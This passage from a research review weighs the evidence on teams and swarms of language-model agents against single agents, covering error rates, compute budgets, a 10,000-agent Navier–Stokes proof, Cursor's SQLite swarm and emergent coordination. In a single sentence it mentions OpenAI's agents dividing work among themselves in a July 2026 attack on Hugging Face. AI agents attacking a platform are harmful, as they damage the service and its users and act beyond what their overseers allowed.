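Kim and colleagues also measured how much teams amplify errors, using two methods that gave very different results. The first uses the logs of each run to estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause. By this measure, independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, peer-to-peer teams 7.8 times, hybrid teams 5.1 times and orchestrated teams 4.4 times.

The second measure, the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's, is only about 1.1 to 1.3, so independent agents don't fail 17 times as often. Over all benchmarks, independent teams failed on 63.0% of tasks and single agents on 53.4%, a ratio of 1.18. The measure from the logs also had no significant effect on success once the regression controlled for other properties of the team. Arrangements in which someone checks the work do better on both measures, but the second reflects how often the result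 will be wrong.

### Larger teams and mixed teams

Larger teams need much more coordination. In the runs by Kim and colleagues, doubling the number of agents roughly tripled the number of turns. In their tests of teams of up to nine agents, the weaker of two Google models did best with seven, while the gains for the stronger one had faded by about five.

*Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with one to eight copies of the same model. The copies spoke in turn for three rounds, each reading everything said before, and the first copy then wrote the answer. With models of about 70 billion parameters, accuracy tended to rise at first and then fall as the team grew. With models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, extra agents only made the result worse. The number of tokens grew with the square of the number of agents, so the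 largest teams did worse despite having the largest budgets.

Accuracy might have fallen in larger teams because models can lose track of long conversations. To test this, the researchers added neutral text until the conversations were equally long for all team sizes, and accuracy still rose and then fell as teams grew. In abstract algebra, for example, it was 61% with two agents, 73% with four and 65% with eight. However, each of these figures comes from 17 questions asked three times, so four agents gave only six more correct answers than two.

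Mixing different models has helped little in practice, although it should help because copies of one model share so many errors. Variety has a drawback when the only way to get it is to add a weaker model. Kim and colleagues tried 13 mixed teams on web research. Those with an orchestrator scored on average 12.6 points below teams that used only the stronger model, and peer-to-peer teams scored 2.0 points above, mostly because of their stronger members. Anthropic's models were an exception in a related test, in which a weak orchestrator with strong workers solved 42% of the tasks and an all-strong team solved 32%. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi combined two small models from different companies. Their errors were less correlated than those of copies, but voting gained only 0.3 points.

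### Why one agent should have the advantage

There is also a theoretical reason to expect a single agent to do well. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, base it on the data processing inequality, a basic result of information theory. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything that a single agent has in its context, and *M* the messages that the members of a team pass on. The team writes *M* using only what is in *C*. The inequality then states that

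*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*)

where *I*(*Y*; *X*) measures how much knowing *X* reduces uncertainty about *Y*. Summarising or rewording *C* can lose information about the answer but can't add any.

The best possible single agent therefore makes no more errors than the best possible reader of the messages. An agent that has *C* could write the same messages to itself and apply whatever rule the team uses to turn them into an answer.

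This conclusion assumes that the agent makes perfect use of its context. Real models overlook facts in long or cluttered texts, so an agent works with a degraded version of *C*. The inequality doesn't establish whether that version contains more information than *M*. A team whose members each read a short, relevant passage may therefore do better than one agent that reads the whole context and misses parts of it. Tran and Kiela expect the single agent to do better when the context is clear, and its advantage to shrink as the context gets worse.

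The inequality also covers only information and doesn't account for the effort of reasoning. A discussion that adds no new facts may still lead a model to an answer it would have missed in one attempt. Experiments are needed to determine whether discussion is a better use of tokens than more thinking by one agent.

Tran and Kiela compared a single agent with five kinds of team on questions that require combining several facts. They gave the single agent and each team the same total number of thinking tokens, which are the tokens a model uses to reason before it answers. The figures are averages over four models and two sets of questions.

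| Thinking tokens | One agent | Agents working in sequence | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% |

The teams led at 100 tokens, but that budget left too little room for useful reasoning in either system, so their lead is weak evidence of how well they reason. At every larger budget, the single agent was either the best system or statistically tied with the best. It did not lead in every individual result, though; with 500 tokens, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 60.0% on one set of questions as a single agent and 66.0% as a sequence of agents.

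Some of the teams' remaining success may come from how the budget worked. When a single Gemini agent was allowed to think for longer, its visible reasoning stopped well short of the limit, while a team made several calls and produced more visible reasoning. Telling the single Gemini agent to examine the question before answering often improved its accuracy without a larger budget. The budget also excluded prompts, so any extra text the teams read did not count towards it.

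### The wider record

PACE brings together nine studies with 516 team configurations and sorts their comparisons by each team's opponent. This matters because beating a single answer means much less than beating an opponent with the same computing budget.

| Opponent of the team | Comparisons | Average difference in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One answer from one model | 358 | −3.2 points |
| A vote over several separate answers | 360 | −5.1 points |
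| A single agent under the same limit on one resource, such as thinking tokens | 114 | −1.2 points |
| Single agents at a comparable cost, read from published graphs | 2 | +2.0 points |

The average is negative even against a single answer. One study that found teams 5.8 points behind contributes 180 of the 516 configurations and pulls the average down. The rows also cover different experiments, so the differences between them don't show the effect of changing the opponent. Measuring that effect requires testing the same teams against two opponents. Of 123 comparisons in which a team beat a single answer, 53 no longer favoured the team when its opponent was a vote. Most of those 53 wins had been small enough to be chance.

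Sajjadi Mohammadabadi acknowledges that the collection is not a fair sample of the field, because six of the nine studies were designed to examine claims about teams sceptically. The third row draws only on Tran and Kiela and on Kim and colleagues, so it doesn't independently confirm their results. It includes only the software and command-line benchmarks from Kim and colleagues, not the financial analysis in which teams did so well. The averages therefore show that a typical reported advantage is fragile, but not how often teams help in general.

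Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran an experiment in which five copies of a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, debated 250 difficult multiple-choice questions for three rounds. Debate was right 56.7% of the time, 1.5 points below the estimate for voting with the same computing budget. Given the uncertainty, debate could be at most 3.5 points better than voting. Mixture-of-agents scored 7.2 points below voting. The debaters were unanimous and wrong on 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five separate answers, so their agreement was weak evidence that they were right.

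Dylan, Brennan and colleagues tested whether better instructions could make a team worth the computing it uses in *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (September 2026). They used a 7-billion-parameter model for household tasks in a text-based simulation. The team had a planner, an executor that chose the actions and a critic. An automatic search improved the instructions for the team, and another did so for a single executor, with the same number of model calls for each search.

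In the final test, the team completed 76.9% of 134 tasks and the single agent 75.4%. The team solved nine tasks that the single agent failed, and the single agent solved seven that the team failed, a difference that could easily be chance (*p* = 0.80). The team made 1.8 times as many calls per task, so the budgets were equal only during the search. The search had left the planner's and the critic's instructions empty, and the critic never changed the executor's decision. The test had too few tasks to rule out a modest advantage for the team. A model this small may also be unable to play three different roles.

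### Recent cases in which teams won

Three papers from October 2026 report that better-organised teams beat single agents on long tasks, but none shows that teams win when both have the same computing budget.

*AutoSwarm* (Li, Li and Huang, 2026) presents a system that gives each agent a defined task and conditions the result must meet. A supervising agent reviews each result before other agents may build on it. On 20 long programming tasks, AutoSwarm completed 10 to 15 percentage points more than a single agent, depending on the model. On PlanCraft, the benchmark on which teams had done so badly, it solved 74.4% of 117 problems, compared with 60.7% for a single agent.

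They also tried Kim and colleagues' four arrangements on PlanCraft with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna. The orchestrated, peer-to-peer and hybrid teams again did worse than one agent, scoring between 39% and 52%, but independent agents, which had done worst in the earlier study, reached 70.1%. The newer model may not be the whole explanation, because unlike in the earlier study, these agents acted in a shared environment and no separate step merged their answers. Each system had one attempt at each problem. All systems used the same model, but there was no common limit on tokens or calls, so extra computation could account for some or all of the gains.

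Ilin and Richtárik (2026), in *Local Work, Global Progress*, studied agents that plan routes for robots sharing a floor. Each agent improves the routes of its own robots while the others' routes stay fixed, and it learns which collisions its changes would cause. A program then checks every proposal against the whole plan, and a coordinator merges those that don't interfere with each other. Three agents found collision-free plans in every run, and their plans were better than those of one agent that controlled all the robots. Without the information about collisions, the same team rarely avoided them. On a larger task, six agents typically finished about twice as fast as one.

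Ilin and Richtárik also prove that such a team makes steady progress. They assume that the agents' best separate improvements add up to at least a share *μ* of the distance to the best plan, that each agent finds a share *q* of its possible improvement, and that the proposals fall into *κ* groups whose members don't interfere with one another. If the collision information is exact, merging the best group closes on average at least *qμ*/*κ* of the remaining distance in each round. With *q* at 2/3, *μ* at 0.43 and three groups, that is about 10% per round. If the information contains errors, progress stops at a distance from the best plan that depends on the size of the errors. They accept that a team "spends more in total", and compare it to a construction crew that finishes sooner than a single builder.

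The third paper, *Goal-Aware Dynamic Multi-Agent Collaboration for Long-Horizon Tasks* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), looks more closely at why single agents struggle, using 193 single-agent runs on command-line tasks. Another model judged which earlier steps mattered for the current one, and their share fell from 33% to 14% as a run went on. Tran and Kiela expect a single agent to lose its advantage in this kind of cluttered context.

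Dividing the work among agents with separate contexts was not enough to solve the problem. In six common team designs, agents strayed from the goal two to five times as often as a single agent, mostly by repeating what another agent had already tried. Between 4% and 30% of messages were irrelevant to the agent that received them. In the system that Shen and colleagues propose, every agent keeps the original instruction in view, agents create subtasks only when needed, and each result must pass a check. They report that it performed better than the single agents and teams they compared it with. The system also used fewer tokens than other teams on tasks that both solved, but that comparison doesn't show how a single agent would perform with the same budget.

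### Which tasks favour a team

The best predictor of a gain is whether **agents can work on parts of the task separately**. Difficulty alone is a poor guide. Financial analysis and PlanCraft score 0.41 and 0.42 on Kim and colleagues' complexity scale, which runs from 0 to 1, yet teams did far better than one agent on the first and far worse on the second. In financial analysis the agents could investigate different subjects at the same time, while in PlanCraft each step depended on the one before. Similarly, Ilin and Richtárik's proof doesn't cover tasks that get stuck unless two parts change together, as when two pieces of software share an interface and a change to one breaks the other. Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to lose more efficiency on tasks with many tools, but the evidence for this became weak when they allowed for the small number of benchmarks.

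A team may also gain when **its members hold different evidence**. If they all have the same text, their messages can't add information about the answer. In an extreme case of synergy, different pieces of evidence are worthless until the agents combine them. Suppose three agents each see a different coin toss and must say whether the total number of heads is odd. Any one or two of them can only guess, but all three together can work out the answer.

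Models are not always good at combining evidence, though. In another of Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's tests, five agents chose among four candidates. The facts they all shared favoured a wrong candidate, while the private facts scattered among them favoured the right one. Debate found the right candidate 18.2% of the time, compared with 1.0% for a vote among agents that didn't communicate, with almost the same amount of computing. But a random choice would have been right 25% of the time, and debaters who received messages about unrelated questions were right 24.8% of the time. A single call with all the facts was right 92.5% of the time. All five agents mentioned all their private facts in only 6% of the cases. It makes more sense to put all the evidence into one context when it fits comfortably.

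Teams also need **a reliable way to reject bad changes**. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi explains why with a simple model of debate. In each round, a wrong agent becomes right with probability *a*, and a right agent becomes wrong with probability *b*. As the rounds go on, accuracy moves towards

*a* / (*a* + *b*)

If *a* is 0.2 and *b* is 0.1, accuracy moves towards 67%. Agents that start at 50% improve, while agents that start at 80% get worse, which is one possible reason for the saturation that Kim and colleagues found. If a checker blocks nine out of ten changes from right to wrong and lets every correction through, *b* falls to 0.01 and accuracy moves towards 95%, so even agents that start at 80% can gain from another round.

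AutoSwarm's results fit this explanation. When Li and colleagues removed the supervisors' reviews, success on PlanCraft fell from 74.4% to 61.5%, almost to the level of a single agent. But a single agent could use a checker too. If only the team can run the tests or look up the source, a comparison can't separate the effect of having several agents from the effect of having a checker.

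## What do swarms of hundreds or thousands of agents add?

Swarms mainly add speed. When Anthropic tested teams of up to 100 agents, most of the gain came with the first ten, and the larger teams got to similar results sooner. Some evidence, from very few tasks, suggests that teams can also reach results that a single agent wouldn't reach however long it worked.

### Agents that learn to work together

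Developers built most of the teams in earlier experiments by using prompts to organise models that had learned to work alone. OpenAI now sometimes trains its models in environments with other agents, gives them tools to message one another and encourages them to achieve objectives together, according to September 2026 interviews with OpenAI researcher Noam Brown reported in the newsletter Understanding AI.

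Brown called this behaviour very difficult to train. Earlier reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, had learned to work alone, and messages from other agents disrupted their work. He attributed the improvement mainly to models becoming more general and more powerful.

The newer agents need less direction and can divide work among themselves, as OpenAI's agents did in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In One Useful Thing's *The Dot and the Swarm*, the management scholar Ethan Mollick writes that he had expected people would have to design teams of agents about as carefully as they build companies. He now thinks he was wrong, because the models have learned to organise work themselves.

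Results from 2025 may therefore understate what current teams can do. The 45% threshold that Kim and colleagues found depends partly on coordination overhead, so it should rise if training reduces that overhead. Other limits have little to do with how well agents cooperate. A step that needs another step's result has to wait for it, and copies of one model are still likely to share many of their mistakes.

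### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The largest swarm to attract wide attention worked on the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The problem is to determine whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smooth always stays smooth, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time, which is called a singularity. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* presented a proof that a singularity can form. In the proof, a smooth outside force acts on a fluid that starts at rest. A vortex in the fluid then shrinks and speeds up without limit, while the total energy stays finite.

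The agents ran on an unreleased model. OpenAI divided them into groups working on different versions of the problem, with some trying to prove that flows stay smooth and others that they can break down. Agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their own group. Nearly 100 of them first took about 50 hours to solve an easier problem about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity.

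OpenAI then moved agents over from other problems and gave them the Euler solution. It encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used Codex, its programming agent, to collect each group's most useful insights and pass them on to the others. It also switched the agents to a further trained version of the model when one became available. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours to write the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

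The work on Navier–Stokes took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens of output. On average, each of the 10,000 agents sent about 270 messages, or roughly three an hour, and produced about 48,000 tokens of output per message. Unless the messages were very long, the agents used most of their computation for their own reasoning.

Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, calculated that the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the Navier–Stokes share would be about $6.5 million, though the internal model may cost more or less to run.

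A few days after the announcement, International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reported that no one had independently verified the proof and that the Clay Institute had not accepted it. The written proof is 165 pages long, according to NDTV Profit's *$1 Million Math Mystery Solved By 10,000 AI Agents In 88 Hours?*. The institute considers a prize only after a proof has been published in a qualifying outlet, at least two years have passed and mathematicians generally accept it. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize. The Lean version makes a faulty step much less likely, but mathematicians still have to confirm that the statement it proves is the one the institute posed.

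A dispute over credit also bears on how much the swarm found for itself. Scientific American reports that the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge had found a breakdown in the Euler equations. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of their progress and adopted their method for the full problem. OpenAI denies this. It says that it started work after hearing a rumour, but that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was public. Its Euler proof uses a different method from theirs, but its Navier–Stokes proof uses a similar one.

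Even if the proof is correct, it doesn't show that the problem needed a swarm. Brown said he had no evidence that 10,000 agents were necessary, and said 1,000 might have done nearly as well. OpenAI had not tried a smaller swarm for comparison because running thousands of agents is expensive. Brown gave the credit to the model, and Understanding AI quotes him as saying, "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent."

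Brown's figure is a judgement, because OpenAI has no run of the same model working alone to compare with the swarm. The Euler result gives him some support, since a group about a hundredth of the size solved a problem that OpenAI had not expected it to solve. OpenAI's staff also did some of the coordinating by deciding which problem should get the most agents and having insights passed from one group to another.

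### More agents or more time

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a report released with the model, compares teams of different sizes, which OpenAI did not do. According to Understanding AI's summary, the largest gain came between one agent and ten, and the gains beyond ten were much smaller. With two hours to work, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller teams caught up when they had more time.

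Running 100 agents for two hours takes 200 agent-hours, the same as running ten agents for 20 hours. If the ten reach the same score by then, the other 90 agents only saved time. The step from one agent to ten is harder to interpret, because the newsletter describes teams of 10 and 30 catching up with the team of 100 but does not describe one agent catching up with ten.

Small teams don't always save time. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), teams did better than a single agent on ProgramBench, a set of programming tasks, but cost more and took longer. A single agent made about 20 tool calls per task, while the teams made between 44 and 140. The teams' gains were largest on the easy tasks, whereas one would expect the largest gains on hard tasks if teams could solve problems that a single agent couldn't. Extra computation doesn't always improve results,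 either. When Dylan and colleagues gave their team of small models two to three times as much computation as a single agent, both completed 73.9% of the tasks.

The best evidence that teams add capability comes from a paper that researchers at Microsoft Research and UC Berkeley released on 17 September 2026. Understanding AI reports that their teams of agents scored higher than individual agents on some benchmarks, even when the individual agents had plenty of time and resources. Only a team finished one of the tasks. Teams helped most on long tasks where agents can check their progress.

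"Plenty of time" is a weaker condition than an equal budget, and the newsletter itself treats the question as open.

*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) compares a team with single agents on one machine-learning task, predicting the labels of points in a network. The table shows three setups, each using 12 agent-hours in total.

| Use of 12 agent-hours | Average score |
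|---|---|
| One agent for 12 hours | 52.7 |
| A team of two for 6 hours | 57.4 |
| Two separate agents for 6 hours each, keeping the better result | About 57.9 |

The last figure is an estimate. Six-hour agents averaged 52.0, and the normal distribution the paper fits to their scores has a standard deviation of 10.5. The better of two independent draws from that distribution averages 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, or 52.0 + 5.9 = 57.9.

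The team clearly beat the agent that worked twice as long, which gained only 0.7 points in its second six hours. But two agents that never exchanged messages should have done about as well as the team, so its advantage at this budget could come entirely from having a second attempt.

Communication may help with larger budgets. At 120 agent-hours, the best of ten teams scored 75.5, while the best result from separate six-hour agents was 71.4. But the fitted distributions predict a higher score for separate agents (71.6) than for teams (69.8), and ten team runs are too few to show which is right. All the runs were scheduled for 12 hours, and the six-hour scores were taken halfway through. An agent told it had only six hours might have paced its work differently.

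### The price of speed

Economists describe the trade between speed and total effort with a number λ, the "stepping on toes" parameter. If one agent makes progress at a certain rate, *N* agents together progress *N*^λ times as fast. A job that takes one agent *T* hours then takes the group *T*/*N*^λ hours. Multiplying by *N* gives the total effort:

agent-hours = *N* × *T*/*N*^λ = *N*^(1 − λ) × *T*

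If λ is 1, a hundred agents work a hundred times as fast as one, with the same total effort. If λ is 0, extra agents add no speed. Understanding AI reports an estimate by Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, that λ is between 0.5 and 0.7 for swarms of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. He notes that this is close to economists' estimates for human teams.

| λ | Speed of 100 agents | Agent-hours used by 100 agents | Speed of 10,000 agents | Agent-hours used by 10,000 agents |
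|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 times | 10 times | 100 times | 100 times |
| 0.6 | 16 times | 6 times | 251 times | 40 times |
| 0.7 | 25 times | 4 times | 631 times | 16 times |

The table compares each swarm with one agent doing the same job. With λ at 0.6, a hundred agents finish about 16 times as fast but use about six times as many agent-hours. Fan and colleagues' collaboration gain compares a team with a single agent on the same budget. If it measured the amount of progress, it would be only about 0.16 for this swarm.

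These figures give a rough idea of what Brown's remark about 1,000 agents could mean. If λ was 0.6 for the Navier–Stokes swarm, a tenth of the agents would have taken about four times as long (15 days instead of 88 hours) and used 40% of the agent-hours. One agent would have taken about two and a half years. However, Ord's estimate is for a different model, and the Opus 5.5 results suggest that λ may fall as a swarm grows.

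The formula also assumes that a single agent keeps making progress at a steady rate, but the agents that gained 0.7 points in their second six hours did not. If a single agent gets stuck, giving it more time can't substitute for a team, although separate fresh attempts might.

Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, also distinguishes finishing sooner from solving harder problems. He accepts that more agents help with the first but argues that they help much less with the second. He calculates that if output grows as a power of input, doubling the output takes four times the input with an exponent of 0.5, 32 times with 0.2, and 1,024 times with 0.1. Logarithmic returns are eventually weaker still, because each tenfold increase in agents adds the same fixed amount. Naam interprets the clearest results from larger teams as showing logarithmic returns or worse on harder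 problems, though he acknowledges that there are fewer experiments than he would like.

### Where the effort goes

The programming-tool company Cursor has measured how swarms waste work. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin describes how Cursor had swarms rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual. The agents had no access to the original code, its tests or the internet. Planner agents split the job into parts, and worker agents wrote the code. Cursor compared its old coordination software with a new version, using the same models and time limit.

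The table shows the two runs with the model Grok 4.5. A merge conflict occurs when agents change the same file in ways the software can't combine.

| | Old swarm | New swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Length of run | Under two hours, then paused | Four hours |
| Merge conflicts | More than 70,000 | Fewer than 1,000 |
| Conflicts in the most contested file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Major components in the program | 54 | 9 |

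The old swarm saved changes about 70 times as fast as the new one, but it wasn't more productive, because its agents mostly interfered with one another's work. Planners had no information about each other's plans and designed the same things separately, so the program ended up with three SQL packages. Workers that ran into a conflict tended to either overwrite the other agent's change or give up their own.

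In the new version, planners make the design decisions themselves and record them in shared documents. They must not give the same question to two groups. A separate agent resolves conflicts. When a file gets too large, the software blocks further changes until another agent has split it up. Several reviewers check the work, each with different information, because no single kind of review caught everything.

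After four hours, the new swarms passed 73% to 85% of a large set of database tests that the agents had never seen, while the old swarms passed 11% to 77%. All the new swarms later reached 100%. With Claude Fable 5 as the planner, the new swarm used 9,908 lines of code for the core of the program, compared with 64,305 for the old one.

The choice of models hardly changed the quality but had a large effect on the cost. Using GPT-5.5 for everything cost $10,565, while using a strong planner, Claude Opus 4.8, with cheap workers cost $1,339. Cursor did not try a weak planner with strong workers, which had done well with Anthropic's models in one of Kim and colleagues' tests.

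Lin suspects that swarms benefit more from how they use context than from working in parallel. A planner never fills its context window with details of the code, and a worker never has to keep track of the whole project. The experiment can't confirm this, because it compares one swarm with another. Cursor also ran two models as single agents, but it graded those runs only informally and draws no conclusions about their quality. The new software also didn't suit every model. GPT-5.6 Sol fell into what Lin calls "runaway spirals", and Cursor left it out.

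Rules about who does what can slow agents down. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’* reports on a trial by researchers at Olam Labs and the start-up investor Y Combinator. They gave 50 agents running on GPT-6.1 Sol three hours to build a thriving civilisation in the game Minecraft. Zombies killed many of the agents on the first night, and the swarm abandoned many of its ambitious plans. Later, four agents spent 11 minutes appointing a "sole fertilizer operator" to apply one piece of bone meal to one block of wheat.

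Cursor's planners also have to settle who is responsible for what. Two Minecraft agents that both tried to use the bone meal would have lost a few seconds, but a collision between two Cursor agents can ruin hours of work. The researchers said the behaviour resembled what they had seen in programming agents, so the problem is probably not confined to games.

Messages were more useful when one agent had discovered something the others needed. In a match between ten GPT agents and ten agents running on Claude Opus 5.5, a fault stopped the players from breaking blocks. The GPT agents found the cause and shared workarounds, while several of the Claude agents concluded that breaking blocks was impossible. The researchers suggest comparing swarms of different sizes next, so it is still unclear whether five agents would have built a better settlement than fifty.

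### When speed becomes capability

A team that finishes in a week what would take one agent four months can meet deadlines that the single agent would miss. A team can also be more dependable. In one of Ilin and Richtárik's route-planning tests, the single agent and the team took about the same time in a typical run, but seven of the single agent's runs took more than 700 seconds, compared with two of the team's.

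Faster work has the largest consequences in AI research. A swarm that runs experiments on how to build better models may bring the next model sooner, and that model may be better at the same research, even though working faster doesn't make the swarm itself more intelligent. Brown doesn't expect swarms to make AI research 100 times as fast any time soon, but he doesn't rule out three times. If λ were 0.6 and nothing else slowed the work, tripling the speed would take about six times as many agents, and a hundredfold increase would take more than 2,000 times as many.

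Adding more agents can't speed up research indefinitely, partly because some steps must wait for others. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a factory that wants to produce robots twice as efficiently. No number of engineers could achieve this in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, build them and test them, probably several times over. In AI research, a training run also consists partly of calculations that must wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more runs at once but don't shorten any single run. A million AI researchers would also have to find a million useful things to do and learn from one another's results.

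Common models of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves AI at an ever faster rate, leave out this limit. Naam describes one by Eth and Davidson in which twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers. In another, by Chan and colleagues, doubling the research effort makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast. With λ at 0.6, doubling the number of agents makes the work go only about 1.5 times as fast. Naam also reports that, for each researcher, OpenAI came to use 124 times as many tokens but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments.

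According to Trammell, the outcome depends on how fast "parallelization technology" improves, meaning anything that lets more researchers work usefully at once. Cursor's rebuilt coordination software is a small example. If the technology keeps pace with the growing number of AI researchers, the usual models hold. If it improves more slowly than their number grows but faster than AI as a whole, an explosion still happens, but more slowly. If it improves even more slowly than that, progress may become faster than it is today but not keep accelerating.

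AI researchers have some advantages over human ones, because new copies start with everything the model knows and can share code and results without years of training. But the copies think alike. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects developers will eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones, though they are currently much less varied.

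In lectures from November 2026, Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, predicts much faster gains within a year or two as AI begins to automate AI research (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). He thinks this could soon lead to billions of agents that are better than the best people at almost everything. His forecast is partly about a different question from Naam's argument. Naam doubts that adding copies of today's models would produce repeated breakthroughs, while Christiano expects each agent to become more capable and think faster as well. Better agents would still face the limits on parallel work, but each one would get further before reaching them.

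AI research may also suit swarms better than most work, because it consists of long tasks on which agents can measure their progress. Teams did best on such tasks in the Microsoft and Berkeley experiments, so λ could be higher than Ord's range. To test this, Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as making the small language model NanoGPT cheaper to train, and the same amount of time. Researchers could then see at what size the agents begin to repeat one another's work, and how far that point moves with better coordination software.

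## What do groups of agents do that nobody programmed, and how is it measured?

Groups of language-model agents can settle on shared names, take up different roles and build on what others have left behind, without anyone telling them to. These patterns are emergent because they come from the agents' interaction. Researchers use statistics to check that a pattern is real, and controls to find out where it comes from. Some of these patterns do not improve the group's performance.

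### Information that agents hold jointly

You can't tell from a team's score whether its members coordinate, because agents that ignore one another may score just as well. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) looks instead for synergy, the information that agents carry only together.

Suppose two agents try to reach a total of 50, and each guesses either 20 or 30 at random. They succeed if one guesses 20 and the other 30. The chance of success is still 50% once you know one guess, but knowing both tells you whether they succeeded. Each guess alone therefore carries 0 bits of information about success, and the pair carries 1 bit, all of it synergy.

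Information can also be redundant or unique. If the second agent always copies the first, either guess is enough to predict the total, so the information is redundant. If the second agent always guesses 20, only the first agent's guess helps to predict the total, and its information is unique. For each pair of agents, Riedl splits the information into these parts:

*I*(*X*₁, *X*₂; *T*) = *U*₁ + *U*₂ + *R* + *S*

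*X*₁ and *X*₂ are the two agents' current guesses, and *T* is the pair of guesses they make in the next round. *U*₁ and *U*₂ are the unique parts, *R* is the redundant part and *S* is the synergy. The group's score is the median of *S* over all pairs of agents.

A second measure uses the error of the whole group, *V*, which is the sum of the guesses minus the target:

*I*(*V* now; *V* next) − Σ *I*(*X*ₖ now; *V* next)

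The result is positive if the group's current error predicts its next error better than the members' separate guesses do when their contributions are added up. If several members carry the same information, the formula subtracts it several times, so the result may be negative even in a group that has synergy.

### The number-guessing game

In Riedl's main experiment, ten agents running on GPT-4.1 each guess a whole number from 0 to 50, and the guesses must add up to a hidden number. The agents don't know how many others there are or what the others guess. After each round they learn only whether the sum was too high or too low.

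Agents that all think alike get stuck in this game. If all ten guess the same number, the sum is always a multiple of ten. With a target of 163, the group swings between 160 and 170 forever. To hit the target, some agents have to guess 16 while others guess 17.

Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts:

- The plain prompt explains the game and recommends starting from the middle of the remaining range.
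- The persona prompt also gives each agent a character, such as a Serbian quantum-computing engineer who likes classical music.
- The third prompt gives each agent a character and also tells it to think about what others might guess, consider what roles they might be playing and complement them.

Agents may appear to coordinate when they are only reacting to the same feedback. Riedl therefore removed time trends from the guesses and compared the results with shuffled data. One shuffle swaps guesses between agents within a round, which destroys any stable roles. Another rearranges the rounds in short blocks, which breaks the connection between agents' current and later behaviour. Riedl also compared the groups with simple programs that search the range mechanically and don't coordinate.

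Under each prompt, the 200 groups together showed more synergy than the shuffled data, but most individual groups did not show it clearly. The pairwise measure was statistically significant in about 32% of groups. The measure based on the group's error was significant in only 3.5%, less than the 5% expected by chance. However, a test that combined all the groups was highly significant.

The prompts differed more in the kind of coordination they produced. To gauge whether agents were working towards the same goal, Riedl measured how well the guesses of three agents together predicted the group's next error. The result was close to zero with the plain and persona prompts but clearly positive with the third. Agents given the third prompt also differed from one another most consistently, with some regularly guessing higher than others. Only this prompt combined distinct roles with a shared goal.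 The idea of having roles came from Riedl, whose prompt told agents to complement one another, but the agents worked out for themselves who would guess high and who would guess low.

The findings on synergy also depend on the statistical method. Riedl normally sorted guesses into two ranges, high and low. With three ranges, only the third prompt showed pairwise synergy when the mechanical programs were the baseline, but every prompt except the third showed it under a simple correction for time trends.

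The share of groups that found the hidden number did not differ significantly between the three prompts. Groups with both synergy and redundancy did better, but neither predicted success alone. A plausible reason is that complementary guesses help only if the agents also react to the error in the same direction.

This effect is hard to measure because groups that fail play longer, which gives synergy more time to develop. Riedl therefore used only the first ten rounds for this analysis. The third prompt appeared to raise the success rate by about three percentage points through its effect on synergy, but the 95% confidence interval just reached zero.

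Thinking about other agents can also make a group less successful. Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models, and with three of them the third prompt led to fewer successes than personas alone. With the reasoning model Qwen3, the success rate fell from 71% to 58%. Qwen3 agents tended to reason in circles about what the others might be doing, and Riedl had to add an instruction to repeat the last guess if they kept reconsidering.

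### A general factor for groups

Riedl's measures describe how a group coordinates in one game. Researchers have also studied whether some groups are better than others at almost everything. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarise this tendency as a general intelligence factor, which is a weighted combination of test scores that accounts for as much as possible of what the scores have in common.

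In 2010, Anita Woolley and colleagues reported a similar factor for groups of people, which they called collective intelligence. *Identifying Collective Intelligence Factor in LLM Agent Groups* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that this factor accounted for more than 40% of the variation in the groups' performance. Groups scored higher if their members were more socially sensitive and shared the conversation more equally, and if more of them were women. A larger 2021 study led by Riedl found that how a group worked together predicted the factor better than its members' intelligence did.

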